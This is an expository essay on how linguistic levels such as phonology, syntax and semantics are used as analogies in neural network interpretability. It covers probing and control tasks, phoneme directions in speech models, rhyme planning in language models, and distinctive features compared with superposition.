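# Linguistic levels as an analogy for neural network internals: phonology, syntax and semantics in interpretability

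## The levels of language, the parts of a neural network and three ways to match them

Linguists describe a language at several levels: its speech sounds, the forms of its words, the structure of its sentences, what the sentences mean and what people do with them. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have borrowed this vocabulary. Some write that the lower layers of a language model "do syntax" and the higher layers "do semantics". Others compare the units a network learns to phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish words, or its connected parts to a grammar. This research belongs to the field of interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the attempt to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do, rather than only record their outputs.

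Some of this talk may be meant literally and be right: a network trained on English text may well store something about English nouns. Some of it is analogy, which can guide research or merely decorate it. Telling these cases apart takes a little linguistics, some knowledge of how a network computes, and a standard for judging analogies.

### One sentence at every level

"The dogs barked" is short enough to go through completely.

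*Mental Grammar*, in Essentials of Linguistics, defines phonetics as the study of speech sounds and phonology as the study of how each language's grammar organises them. The plural ending is spelled with an s in both "dogs" and "cats", but it is pronounced [z] in "dogs" and [s] in "cats". The two sounds are much the same, except that the vocal folds vibrate during [z], which linguists call voiced, and not during [s], which they call voiceless. Anderson (2018) explains in *Allomorphs* that a plural written with -s ends in [s] after a voiceless sound, as in "carrots", and in [z] after a voiced one, as in "worms", while words like "churches" take a longer form with a short vowel.

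That regularity belongs to phonology. So does the contrast between "barked" and "parked", which differ only in their first sound. Because replacing /b/ with /p/ can produce a different word, the two sounds are different phonemes of English. They differ in voicing, which phonologists call a distinctive feature, meaning one of the properties, usually two-valued, that combine to define a language's phonemes.

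Morphology deals with the make-up of words. "Dogs" consists of "dog" and the suffix -s, and "barked" consists of "bark" and -ed. Linguists call these pieces morphemes, the smallest units that carry meaning. Morphemes differ from the units of phonology. The plural endings [s] and [z] are two sounds but one morpheme, since both mean "more than one". eCampusOntario's *Allomorphy* also gives the plurals "mice", formed by changing a vowel, and "sheep", which is the same as the singular, so the plural morpheme need not correspond to any particular stretch of sound.

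At the level of syntax, "the dogs" is a phrase and the subject of the verb "barked". Other words can come between a subject and its verb. In "The dogs that chased the cat bark", the noun next to the verb is "cat", but the verb is plural to agree with "dogs".

Semantics covers what the sentence asserts, namely that certain dogs barked at some time in the past. Pragmatics covers what a speaker gets across by asserting it. If a host asks at breakfast how the night was and the guest answers, "The dogs barked," the guest is complaining of bad sleep without mentioning it. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* (2006), someone turns down lunch by mentioning a one o'clock class and the need to prepare for it. The boundary is not sharp, because even what the guest literally said, including which dogs and which night, depends partly on who is speaking, when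 and to whom. Linguists also disagree about whether the levels are separate parts of language or only convenient ways of describing it.

Much of the comparison with networks depends on a relation between levels that linguists call duality of patterning. In its best-known statement, from 1960, the linguist Charles Hockett said that meaningful elements consist of "small arrangements of a relatively very small stock of distinguishable sounds", and that those sounds mean nothing by themselves. Language therefore combines units in two stages, first meaningless sounds into meaningful elements such as words, and then those elements into sentences. The d, o and g of "dog", for example, have no meaning separately, but together they mean a kind of animal, and the word can then be used in a sentence.

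Most linguists think every human language has duality. Blevins (2012), in *Duality of patterning*, argues that it is only a strong statistical tendency. The example sentence contains one exception, the z of "dogs", which is a single sound that means plural. In Kabardian, a language of the Caucasus, a single consonant can mean "say". In Isthmus Mixe, spoken in Mexico, even one distinctive feature can carry meaning. Raising the tongue towards the palate during the first consonant of "illness" changes the meaning to "her illness". Al-Sayyid Bedouin Sign Language, a young language with a large vocabulary and a stable word order, may lack duality altogether.

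A language also doesn't need meaningless sounds to have many words. Blevins describes an imaginary language with 80 consonants and two vowels in which every consonant has its own meaning. With stems of at most three sounds, it would still have 19,440 stems. People tend to use the word "duality" for two properties at once. The first is that a small stock of parts can yield a large stock of wholes, which is also true of Lego and chemistry. The second is much more specific: the parts mean nothing until they combine. Anyone who claims to have found duality in a network has to show the second property as well as the first.

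### From tokens to learned features

A typical language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Unlike networks that take recorded speech as input, it receives no sound. "Cats" and "dogs" end in the same letter but different sounds, [s] and [z], so anything the model learns about this difference must come from indirect evidence in writing, such as rhymes or pronunciation guides.

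Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens inside one. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and then revises that list in a series of layers. Every layer has an attention part and a feedforward part. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that at the position of "barked" the model can add something about "dogs". The feedforward part then works on each position separately. Both add their result to the list that was already there:

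$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{attention}^{l} + \text{feedforward}^{l}$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the list of numbers at one position after layer $l$. Such a list, computed at a given layer for a given input, is called an activation. The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, so something that layer 2 wrote can still be readable at layer 20. Finding it at layer 20 therefore doesn't show which layer computed it.

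The feedforward part contains neurons, each contributing a single number. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how neurons turned out to respond to several kinds of input, although early researchers had hoped that each would stand for one thing. Many researchers therefore look for directions in the activations instead. A learned feature is a direction that researchers treat as one unit of what the network represents, and it is present to the degree that an activation points that way. A layer can have more learned features than neurons if the features share neurons, which is called superposition.

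To find learned features, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

$$x \approx a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots$$

The $d$ are the directions, the $a$ are their strengths, and for any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. The SAE is trained without labels. Afterwards, a person or another model looks at the texts in which a direction is strong and gives it a name, such as "plural noun". Linguistic terms usually enter at this step, as interpretations of the directions.

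A circuit is a set of connected network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For "The dogs that chased the cat", a circuit might use attention to carry "plural" from "dogs" to the end of the phrase, where feedforward neurons then raise the probability of "bark" over "barks". Researchers can test this explanation with an intervention, in which they change an activation and see whether the output changes. If they remove "plural" from the activation at "dogs" and the model switches to "barks", the network was using that information. A cruder method deletes a token from the input and compares the model's probabilities before and after.

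Linguists' levels come from outside the network, which limits what a search based on them can find. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, in which researchers take a network apart and then ask what each part does, from concept-based interpretability, in which they choose concepts beforehand and look for parts that match. A search for syntax is concept-based, so it can miss what nobody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People might do such sums by carrying digits, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. The early finds in text networks that Barez and colleagues list include neurons that track negation and syntactic structure, but also neurons that track the length of a line, for which linguistics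 has no level.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Much of the evidence for linguistic levels in networks comes from probes. The basic idea, as Belinkov (2021) puts it in *Probing Classifiers*, is to train a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. In practice researchers take sentences in which people have marked, say, the part of speech of every word. They run the network on the sentences, record the activation for each word at one layer, and train a small model to predict the mark from the activation. The plainest kind, a linear probe, computes

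$$\text{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $A$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns, and softmax turns the scores for the possible labels into probabilities. Then comes the test on new sentences. If the probe gets 97% of the words right, the information was there for a reader of the activations.

A probe may recover a property that the network doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) examined this with artificial data, which let the researchers control how closely a property was tied to the task the network had to learn. Their probes recovered the property well above chance even when it was random noise. The study concluded that networks pick up such properties incidentally, though smaller networks do so somewhat less. Because a probe finds a correlation between activations and labels, researchers have to intervene in the network to learn whether it relies on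 the information.

A probe can also mislead by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if an activation preserves the full input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. For example, "dogs" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that recognises the word and has memorised its usual label will be right almost every time, even if the activation contains nothing about the word's role in the sentence. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) makes the same point with "walk", which a probe can learn to label a verb just by recognising the word.

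Hewitt and Liang's remedy is the control task. They take every word in the vocabulary and draw a part-of-speech label for it at random, so that "dogs" might become a preposition and "barked" an article. They then relabel all the sentences, giving each word the same false label wherever it occurs, and train the same kind of probe on the result. No grammar connects the false labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

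$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}$$

The network in their experiments was ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates the spread of transformers, and there were 45 part-of-speech labels.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
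| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes scored about the same on the real labels, but the large probe had also memorised nearly all the random ones. In a harder task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control for this task replaced grammar with an arbitrary rule for each word, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the arbitrary rules (93.0) than on the grammar (92.3).

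*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the method on the grounds that a task in which every word always gets the same label has none of the ambiguity of natural language and may be trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when a random network replaced the trained one, so it depends on the activations too. Low selectivity may therefore mean only that the activations make it very easy to tell which word is which. It is still a useful warning, because a probe that does nearly as well on random labels as on grammar gives little reason to say that the network represents syntax. Even a highly selective probe doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe found.

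### Content, order and structure

A remark such as "this network does syntax before semantics" can run together claims that need different evidence.

The content claim is that a network represents linguistic objects such as phonemes, trees or word senses. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes an early case. Word2Vec, a method from 2013, gives each word a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it. If these lists are treated as points in a space, the step from "walk" to "walked" is parallel to the step from "swim" to "swam". The past tense, a matter of morphology, thus has something like a direction in this space, even though the spelling of the two verbs changes in different ways.

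The order claim is that linguistic levels appear in sequence, across layers or during training. The standard example is a group of 2019 studies reporting that, in the language model BERT, syntactic information appears in earlier layers than semantic information.

The structure claim is that a network's parts are organised like a language, whatever the network was trained on. Someone makes this claim if they call learned features phonemes and circuits a grammar, even in a network that classifies photographs.

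A network can encode more than one linguistic level without arranging them in successive layers. Models like Word2Vec typically have a single hidden layer, yet the same lists of numbers encode both the past tense and relations of meaning (subtract "man" from "king", add "woman", and the nearest word is "queen").

A network's layers can progress from simple to complex features without the network ever processing language. Barez and colleagues describe a 2014 study of a network trained on images, whose early layers detected edges and whose deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. A text network that shows simple properties early and complicated ones late may be doing no more than this. The image network also does not support the structure claim, at least in the version that involves phonemes, because an edge detector represents an edge at a certain place, whereas a phoneme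 has no meaning of its own. If researchers did find an image network that built meaningful units out of meaningless ones, it would be evidence for the structure claim, but it would give them no reason to expect the network to represent nouns.

The order claim depends partly on the content claim, because researchers have to find the levels before they can put them in sequence. They mostly find them with probes, so the weaknesses of probes affect the order claim too. Even with one property and two layers, the layer that looks best can depend on the measure. When Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of ELMo on parts of speech, the probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because words are easier to identify from the first layer.

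### How to judge the analogy

Philosophers of science have a vocabulary for such comparisons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out. An analogy runs from a source, which people already understand, to a target, which they want to understand. The philosopher Mary Hesse, in a book of 1966, put the two in parallel columns. Likenesses between source and target run across the page, and the relations that hold within each of them run down it. What source and target are known to share is the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is whatever holds of the source and may or may not hold of the target. (The entry traces these terms back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921.) An argument from analogy picks something from the neutral part and infers that it carries over. For the order claim the columns might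 begin like this:

| Language (source) | Network (target) | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| The levels can be listed from sound to use | The layers can be listed from input to output | Positive |
| All levels describe the same sentence at once | Each layer runs after the one below it | Negative |
| What a sentence means depends on its syntax | Layers that carry meaning depend on layers that carry syntax | Neutral |

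The last row is the one worth testing by experiment. Hesse required that the relations within each column be causal, that some of the similarities be observable, and that the target not be known to lack any essential property of the source. The encyclopedia entry finds all three conditions too strict. Mathematicians, for instance, reason well by analogy without causal relations. The causal condition is still a good guide here because the levels of language depend on one another. "The dogs chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dogs" contain the same words but differ in meaning because their syntax differs. If intervening on a network's "syntactic" layers left its "semantic" layers unchanged, the most interesting part of the analogy would fail.

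The psychologist Dedre Gentner describes an analogy as a likeness between systems of relations, in which the things related may have nothing in common (Gentner 2025, *Analogy*). Hesse's example was sound and light, where loudness corresponds to brightness and pitch to colour. Each item in one system is matched with exactly one item in the other. People prefer connected systems of relations to isolated likenesses, and once they have matched two systems, they use the source to fill in what is missing in the target. Gentner calls these additions candidate inferences and stresses that they can be false, even when the two systems match well. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of microbes in Antarctica's frozen lakes, which suggest that there might be life on Mars. Present-day Mars fits the comparison better than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago because it is cold, but the ancient planet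 was warmer and probably a better place to live.

From these accounts, and from ordinary experimental practice, one can draw three questions to put to any linguistic description of a network:

1. Is the mapping fixed?
2. Does it predict something that could fail?
3. Does it do better than a description without linguistic terms?

A fixed mapping follows Gentner's rule that each item in an analogy has only one counterpart. If "phoneme" means a neuron when neurons behave as the analogy predicts and a learned feature when they don't, every result will fit the analogy.

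An analogy can also be tested by whether it leads to predictions, as Benjamin Franklin's did in 1749. He listed twelve likenesses between lightning and the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that metal points attract the fluid, and proposed an experiment to see whether they attract lightning. A false analogy can pass this test too. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. Quantum mechanics later gave an entirely different explanation, but the analogy had given the physicists something specific to look for. The encyclopedia entry describes a worse outcome, in which an unproductive analogy becomes entrenched and leads researchers to construct data that conform to it. Probing carries this risk because a probe trained on a linguist's labels can return only those labels.

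The comparison with plainer descriptions owes less to Hesse and Gentner than to the reasoning behind control tasks, where a score is informative only when compared with the score that a simpler explanation would produce. Suppose probes can read parts of speech from layer 3 of some network, but can tell which noun a pronoun refers to only from layer 12. This order fits the description "syntax before semantics", but task difficulty and distance would predict it too, since a word nearly settles its own part of speech, while a pronoun and its noun may be twenty words apart. Word frequency might also predict it, if the words in the harder task were rarer. The linguistic description adds something only where its predictions differ from these. For example, a verb and its subject at opposite ends of a long sentence have a syntactic relation over a long distance, while the difference between "bark"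 in "the dog's bark" and "the tree's bark" is semantic and is settled by the neighbouring word. If the network still handles the verb and its subject in earlier layers, the levels explain something that distance does not. If it settles the sense of "bark" first, distance predicts the order correctly and the levels do not.

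## Phonology: speech sounds in networks, and distinctive features as a model of shared neurons

Researchers use phonology in two ways to study neural networks. Some look for speech sounds inside networks that process speech or text, which is the most literal form of the content claim. Others make a structure claim, using phonologists' distinctive features to explain how a network can represent far more things than it has neurons.

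### Early networks and the phonology their designers supplied

In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. It took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one, with a layer of 80 hidden units (neurons that are neither input nor output) in between. When Sejnowski and Rosenberg compared the hidden units' activity for each pairing of a letter with a sound, the vowels formed one group and the consonants another. The training data didn't label which letters were vowels, but its correct answers were bundles of articulatory properties, such as voicing and tongue height, that differ between vowels and consonants. The answers therefore already contained much of the distinction.

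A year earlier, David Rumelhart and James McClelland had published a network that turned the sounds of an English verb into the sounds of its past tense without any stored rule. For a while during training, it added -ed to irregular verbs, as children do. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that much of the network's success came from the phonological coding of the verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland had described each word as a set of overlapping triples of sounds, and each triple by its distinctive features. "Walked" ends in [t] and "hugged" in [d] because [k] is voiceless and [g] is voiced, and the coding already included voicing. But the coding would have left the network unable to distinguish "algal" (straight) from "algalgal" (ramrod straight) in the Australian language Oykangand, because both words contain the same triples.

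### Phonemes and sound sequences in speech models

Pinker and Prince's objection largely does not apply to many current speech models, because they learn from raw recordings without transcripts. Training hides stretches of a recording, and the network predicts something about what is missing. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained two such models, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, and saved copies during training. They trained probes to identify which of 38 phonemes a speaker was producing and scored the probes by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. After 100 training steps, the best layer of each model scored about 0.18. By the end of training, HuBERT reached 0.76 and wav2vec 2.0 reached 0.83.

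The nearly untrained copies are a useful baseline because they receive the same audio and the same kind of probe. On the separate task of finding boundaries between phonemes, probes already scored 0.65 to 0.68 after 100 training steps, and only 0.76 to 0.79 at the end of training. The boundaries are therefore mostly clear from the acoustics, while the ability to identify phonemes comes mostly from training.

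Phonologists also relate phonemes to one another through distinctive features. English [d] and [t] differ only in voicing, as [b] and [p] do. If a network represented voicing as a direction in its activations, the step from [t] to [d] should be the same as the step from [p] to [b]:

$$[b] \approx [d] - [t] + [p]$$

In *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested such equations on a large scale. They used PanPhon, a database that describes speech sounds by 21 distinctive features, to find every set of four sounds related in this way, which gave 236 sets in their English recordings. An equation passed if its result was closer to real examples of the target sound than other sounds were, though less close than two real examples were to each other. The pass rate was 94% in the best layer of HuBERT, 92% in the best layer of a third model, WavLM, and 61% in wav2vec 2.0. For two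 standard numerical descriptions of the sound spectrum, the rates were only 19% and 0%, so the regularity is not simply present in the signal. The models had been trained only on English, but in recordings from 95 other languages the rate was still 93% for WavLM, although it fell to 45% for HuBERT and 39% for wav2vec 2.0.

These directions are graded. Choi and colleagues added different amounts of the voicing direction to an activation and used a separately trained network to turn the result back into audio. Voicing increased smoothly, with no jump from one phoneme to another. A listener, by contrast, has to decide between "bat" and "pat". Some theories of phonology do allow graded distinctive features, but one would also expect graded directions in a network that represents phonetics, the physical side of speech. Choi and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the directions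 may track either classes of sounds that matter to phonology or only consistent phonetic differences, and their study cannot fully separate the two.

Better evidence for phonology comes from the sequences a language permits. English words can begin with "tr" but not with "tl". De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, synthesised sounds on a scale between /l/ and /r/ and placed them where English allows only one of the two. The model Wav2Vec2, like human listeners, was biased towards the permitted sound. The bias arose in its early transformer layers, even in versions trained without transcripts. Since the ambiguous sound was the same in each context, acoustics alone cannot explain the bias. Frequency might explain it, because a network that learns to fill gaps in speech will come to favour common sequences, whether or not it represents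 a rule. One could test the two explanations, frequency and a rule, with sequences that English lacks altogether. For example, English speakers find "bnif" less bad than "lbif", though no English word begins with "bn" or "lb".

### What a text model can learn about sound

A text-only model can infer sounds from many kinds of indirect evidence. Spelling is a rough guide to pronunciation, and misspellings such as "nite" show which spellings sound alike. Verse puts rhyming words at the ends of neighbouring lines. Writers choose between "a" and "an" by sound, so "an hour" shows that the h in "hour" is silent, unlike the h in "a house". Dictionaries and language courses also print phonetic transcriptions, which give the phonemes explicitly.

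McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, looked for the result in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They began with the list of numbers that stands for a token before the first layer has done anything, and trained a linear probe to predict which phonemes the word contains. The probe was right for about 96% of words, against 42% when random numbers replaced the model's own. Each phoneme thereby received a direction, which they used for an intervention. They asked the model for rhymes with "leet" and changed the numbers for that word:

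$$E' = E + c(\mu - \xi)$$

Here $E$ is the original list, $\xi$ is the direction for the vowel of "leet", $\mu$ is the direction for the vowel of "bed", and $c$ sets the strength. As $c$ grew, the model's suggestions tended to switch to words with the new vowel. So the network was using what the probe had found, or something closely tied to it.

McLaughlin and colleagues also found that one part of the attention mechanism in layer 12 copies this information from the word in the question to the place where the answer begins. The copied information raised the probability of matching sounds in other languages, such as the Arabic letter for "sh" for "plush" and a Hindi ending pronounced "een" for "clean". They then arranged the vowel directions on a chart like the one phoneticians use, which places vowels by tongue position. Front and back vowels mostly appeared at opposite ends, though some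 vowels, including /a/, were in the wrong place.

Spelling could still account for a good part of this. If the numbers for "leet" encode its spelling, a probe can work out most of the phonemes from the letters. The comparison with random numbers doesn't rule that out. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, made this shortcut harder by using only rhyming pairs whose last three letters differ, such as "night" and "kite". Their linear probes had to distinguish 200 such pairs from 200 non-rhyming pairs. At the best layer, the probes were right 81% of the time for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, 71% for BERT and 66% for GPT-2, compared with 50% for guessing. A model may well have learned from spelling that "-ight" and "-ite" sound alike, but that is still knowledge about sound.

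Tokens hinder such knowledge, because a model that receives "night" as a single unit does not receive its letters separately. When Liao and Shi put slashes between the letters so that the model had to process them one by one, the best score for GPT-2 rose from 66% to 79%. They also found that probes count syllables better in words whose tokens coincide with their syllables. At or slightly before the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe explained 94% of the variation for these words, against 79% for words that the tokens split in the wrong places (as when "mu-si-cal" becomes "mus" and "ical"). This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe can count syllables by counting tokens when the two coincide exactly.

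Chinese characters do not spell out their sounds letter by letter, so models get little help from spelling. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) tested language models on Chinese homophones, rhymes and similar-sounding words. The models were excellent at recalling how to pronounce a character, but generally struggled to use this knowledge as flexibly as speakers do. A store of pronunciations would explain the recall, but a model with a phonology should also be able to use the pronunciations flexibly, because a phonology relates sounds to one another.

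### Rhyme as a test

Rhyme is a convenient test of this because it depends on only part of a word's sound, and it is also the best-known case of apparent planning in a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model followed it with a line ending in "rabbit". They examined the model with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that re-expresses what the feedforward parts do as learned features. At the word "it" they found learned features for rhyming with that sound. These activated others for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had started the second line. When they injected a learned feature for a different word, such as "green", the model wrote a line that led up to that word. Across 25 poems, the injected word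 ended the line 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

The learned features for "rabbit" and "habit" stand for whole words, so only the step before them concerns phonology. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) provides evidence that models represent rhyme as more than a list of words that tend to end neighbouring lines. The Qwen-3 models represent the rhyme of "stayed" and "laid" with one learned feature for the vowel and another for the final [d], and these respond to several spellings. The linguistic description is more informative here than the plainer one, because the phonological definition of rhyme gives a reason to expect separate parts and a list of rhyming words does not. The parts also affect what the model writes. When the researchers turned down the rhyme's learned features at the end of the first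 line and turned up those from another poem, the larger models (8 and 14 billion parameters) adopted the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without this intervention, they rhymed correctly at most about 60% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether smaller models plan the rhyming word in advance. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) say in *What's the plan?* that models with as few as a billion parameters do. In 23 open models, they took the average difference between activations for two rhyme sounds and added it at a single token at the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, and the words before it changed too. For example, changing the rhyme to "-ight" turned "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Hanna and Ameisen also saw the words in between change, but found that the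 changed words did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach, so they concluded there was little planning.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested the line break itself in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the line break's entire activation, at every layer, with the activation from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Claude result extends, not as a refutation.

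Part of the disagreement may come from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues could intervene at the line break or at the last word before it, and only the last word worked consistently. The mechanism that Hanna and Ameisen traced would explain this. Near the end of the second line, attention retrieves the rhyme sound from the end of the first. A plan at the line break would be of little use to a model that works this way. The model must still represent the sound, so the content claim does not depend on the dispute over planning.

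### Benzon's comparison

In *Distinctive features in phonology and "polysemanticity" in neural networks*, Bill Benzon (2023) proposed applying distinctive features outside speech, as a model for a puzzling result from Anthropic that 512 neurons can represent tens of thousands of learned features. "Polysemanticity" means that a single neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things.

Benzon starts from the number of English phonemes. There are 24 consonants and, depending on the variety of English, 14 to 25 vowels, which makes 38 to 49 in all. Yet an account that he credits to Roman Jakobson and Morris Halle (1971) needs only 14 distinctive features to describe them. It can do so because each phoneme is a combination of values, and each distinctive feature helps to define many phonemes. Six consonants and three distinctive features are enough to show the pattern:

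| | b | p | d | t | m | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voiced | + | − | + | − | + | + |
| labial (made with the lips) | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| nasal | − | − | − | − | + | + |

Every column is different, so three rows are enough to identify six sounds. In Benzon's comparison, the rows correspond to a network's neurons and the columns to its learned features. Each learned feature involves its own set of neurons, and each neuron belongs to many of these sets.

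The number of distinctive features varies with the theory. The first edition of Jakobson and Halle's *Fundamentals of Language* (1956) listed twelve, and PanPhon has 21. Both are more than are strictly needed to distinguish the phonemes of English. Five two-valued features allow only $2^5 = 32$ combinations, which is too few, but six allow $2^6 = 64$, enough even for 49 phonemes. Fourteen allow $2^{14} = 16{,}384$, of which English uses at most 49, or 0.3%.

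Some of the unused combinations are physically impossible, since the tongue cannot be both high and low. But phonologists also use more features than they need to tell phonemes apart, because they want features to capture what sounds have in common. Six binary digits would be enough to give each phoneme its own number. If the numbers were assigned in an arbitrary order, however, no digit would mean "voiced", and the rule that the plural is [z] after voiced sounds would have to list those sounds one by one.

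### Superposition beside distinctive features

The network's side of the comparison is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) examined in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Give three learned features the directions

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

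which point 120 degrees apart. To read off a learned feature, multiply the activation by its direction, number by number, and add the products. If only the first is active, the activation is $(1, 0)$ and the three readings are $1$, $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. A network that sets negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If the first two are active together, their readings are only $\tfrac{1}{2}$ each, because they interfere. Superposition therefore works well when few learned features are active at once.

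Benzon's mapping fits this picture in one respect. Two learned features share the second neuron and all three share the first, just as "voiced" is shared by many phonemes. The word "feature" makes the mapping easy to get wrong, because a distinctive feature corresponds to a neuron and a learned feature corresponds to a phoneme. Readers who match feature with feature will compare a small closed set, which linguists establish by finding the contrasts that distinguish words, with a very large and open-ended one. A language has a dozen or two distinctive features, most of which have a value in every phoneme, while an SAE has as many learned features as its designers provide for, and nearly all of them are zero on any given input.

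The two codes work differently. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes two strategies that people often confuse. A network that has to represent four colours in four shapes could use composition, with one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, eight in all, so that a red square activates "red" and "square". Or it could give each of the 16 coloured shapes an arbitrary pattern over four neurons. This is the most extreme form of superposition, and no single neuron represents "red". Olah argues that using one strategy leaves less room for the other. A layer of $m$ on-off neurons can represent about $m$ properties that combine freely, or a number that grows exponentially with $m$ if they never combine. A layer can mix the strategies when only a few properties occur at a time.

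Distinctive features are a clear case of composition, since "voiced" is the same property in [b], [d] and [m]. A neuron in superposition is closer to a digit in the arbitrary six-digit code, because the learned features that share it need not have anything in common. If neurons resembled distinctive features, we would expect the learned features that share a neuron to form a sensible class, as the voiced consonants do. But researchers called some neurons polysemantic because they could find no such class for them.

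Another difference is that a speaker produces phonemes one after another, while several learned features are usually active at the same position in a text, and the activation is their sum. If + counts as 1 and − as −1 in the table above, the columns for [b] and [t] add up to 0 for voiced, 0 for labial and −2 for nasal. The columns for [d] and [p] have the same sum, so nobody could tell from the sum which pair produced it. The equation that Choi and colleagues tested, $[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]$, implies this, because it can be rearranged as $[b] + [t] = [d] + [p]$. This regularity makes distinctive features useful in phonology, but it would be a defect in superposition, where different small sets of learned features must have different sums.

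In speech models, distinctive features correspond to learned features rather than to neurons. Voicing is a learned direction, and a phoneme is a combination of several such directions. Good evidence supports this version of the analogy, but it describes how phonemes are composed and doesn't explain the sharing of neurons. Switching between the two versions gives up the fixed mapping that an analogy needs.

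Another problem with matching phonemes to learned features is that a phoneme means nothing by itself, whereas researchers value learned features because they seem to stand for something, such as rabbits or the past tense. To reproduce duality of patterning, in which meaningless elements combine into meaningful ones, neurons would have to correspond to phonemes and learned features to words or morphemes. This third mapping is also flawed, because the order of phonemes matters ("dog" and "god" are different words), while the neurons of a layer are all active together.

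The analogy still illustrates a many-to-many relation, in which a modest number of units can describe a larger number of things because each thing uses several units and each unit is shared by several things. This helps correct the expectation of one neuron per concept, but it doesn't require phonology. Benzon's second example, the roughly 655 tags that characterise more than 9,600 posts on his blog, illustrates the sharing just as well. Nobody would expect those tags to predict how a network computes.

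### Natural classes in BERT

Another idea borrowed from phonology is the natural class, a set of sounds that share certain values of distinctive features. Typically some rule treats these sounds alike. One example is the set of voiceless consonants after which the English plural is [s]. In *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) use the term for the kinds of sentences that BERT's activations distinguish.

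They ran 6,507 English sentences through BERT and recorded activations at the special token that BERT puts before every text and at the sentence's grammatical head, usually the main verb. Either might be expected to summarise the sentence. They then computed the directions in which these activations vary most and read the sentences at either end of each. This avoids a weakness of probes, which require researchers to decide beforehand which categories to look for.

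The groups Nikolaev and Padó found mix properties from different linguistic levels. At the special token, one direction picked out short conversational replies such as "Yeah, I bet" and another picked out short quotations. For the main verbs, layer 3 singled out sentences with "said" and quotation marks, and layer 6 had a direction for commands. In layer 11, where groups based on meaning might be expected, one end of the strongest direction held technical instructions and recipes, and one end of another held sentences beginning with "there's", "it's" and "I'm". Sentence length was a recurring property at all depths except the third layer. Nikolaev and Padó conclude that combinations of several properties define BERT's classes and that there is little sign of any principled semantics in them. They suspect that the classes reflect BERT's training tasks, which were to fill in missing words and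 to judge whether one sentence follows another. A short quotation, for instance, is a good clue to what sort of sentence is likely to come next.

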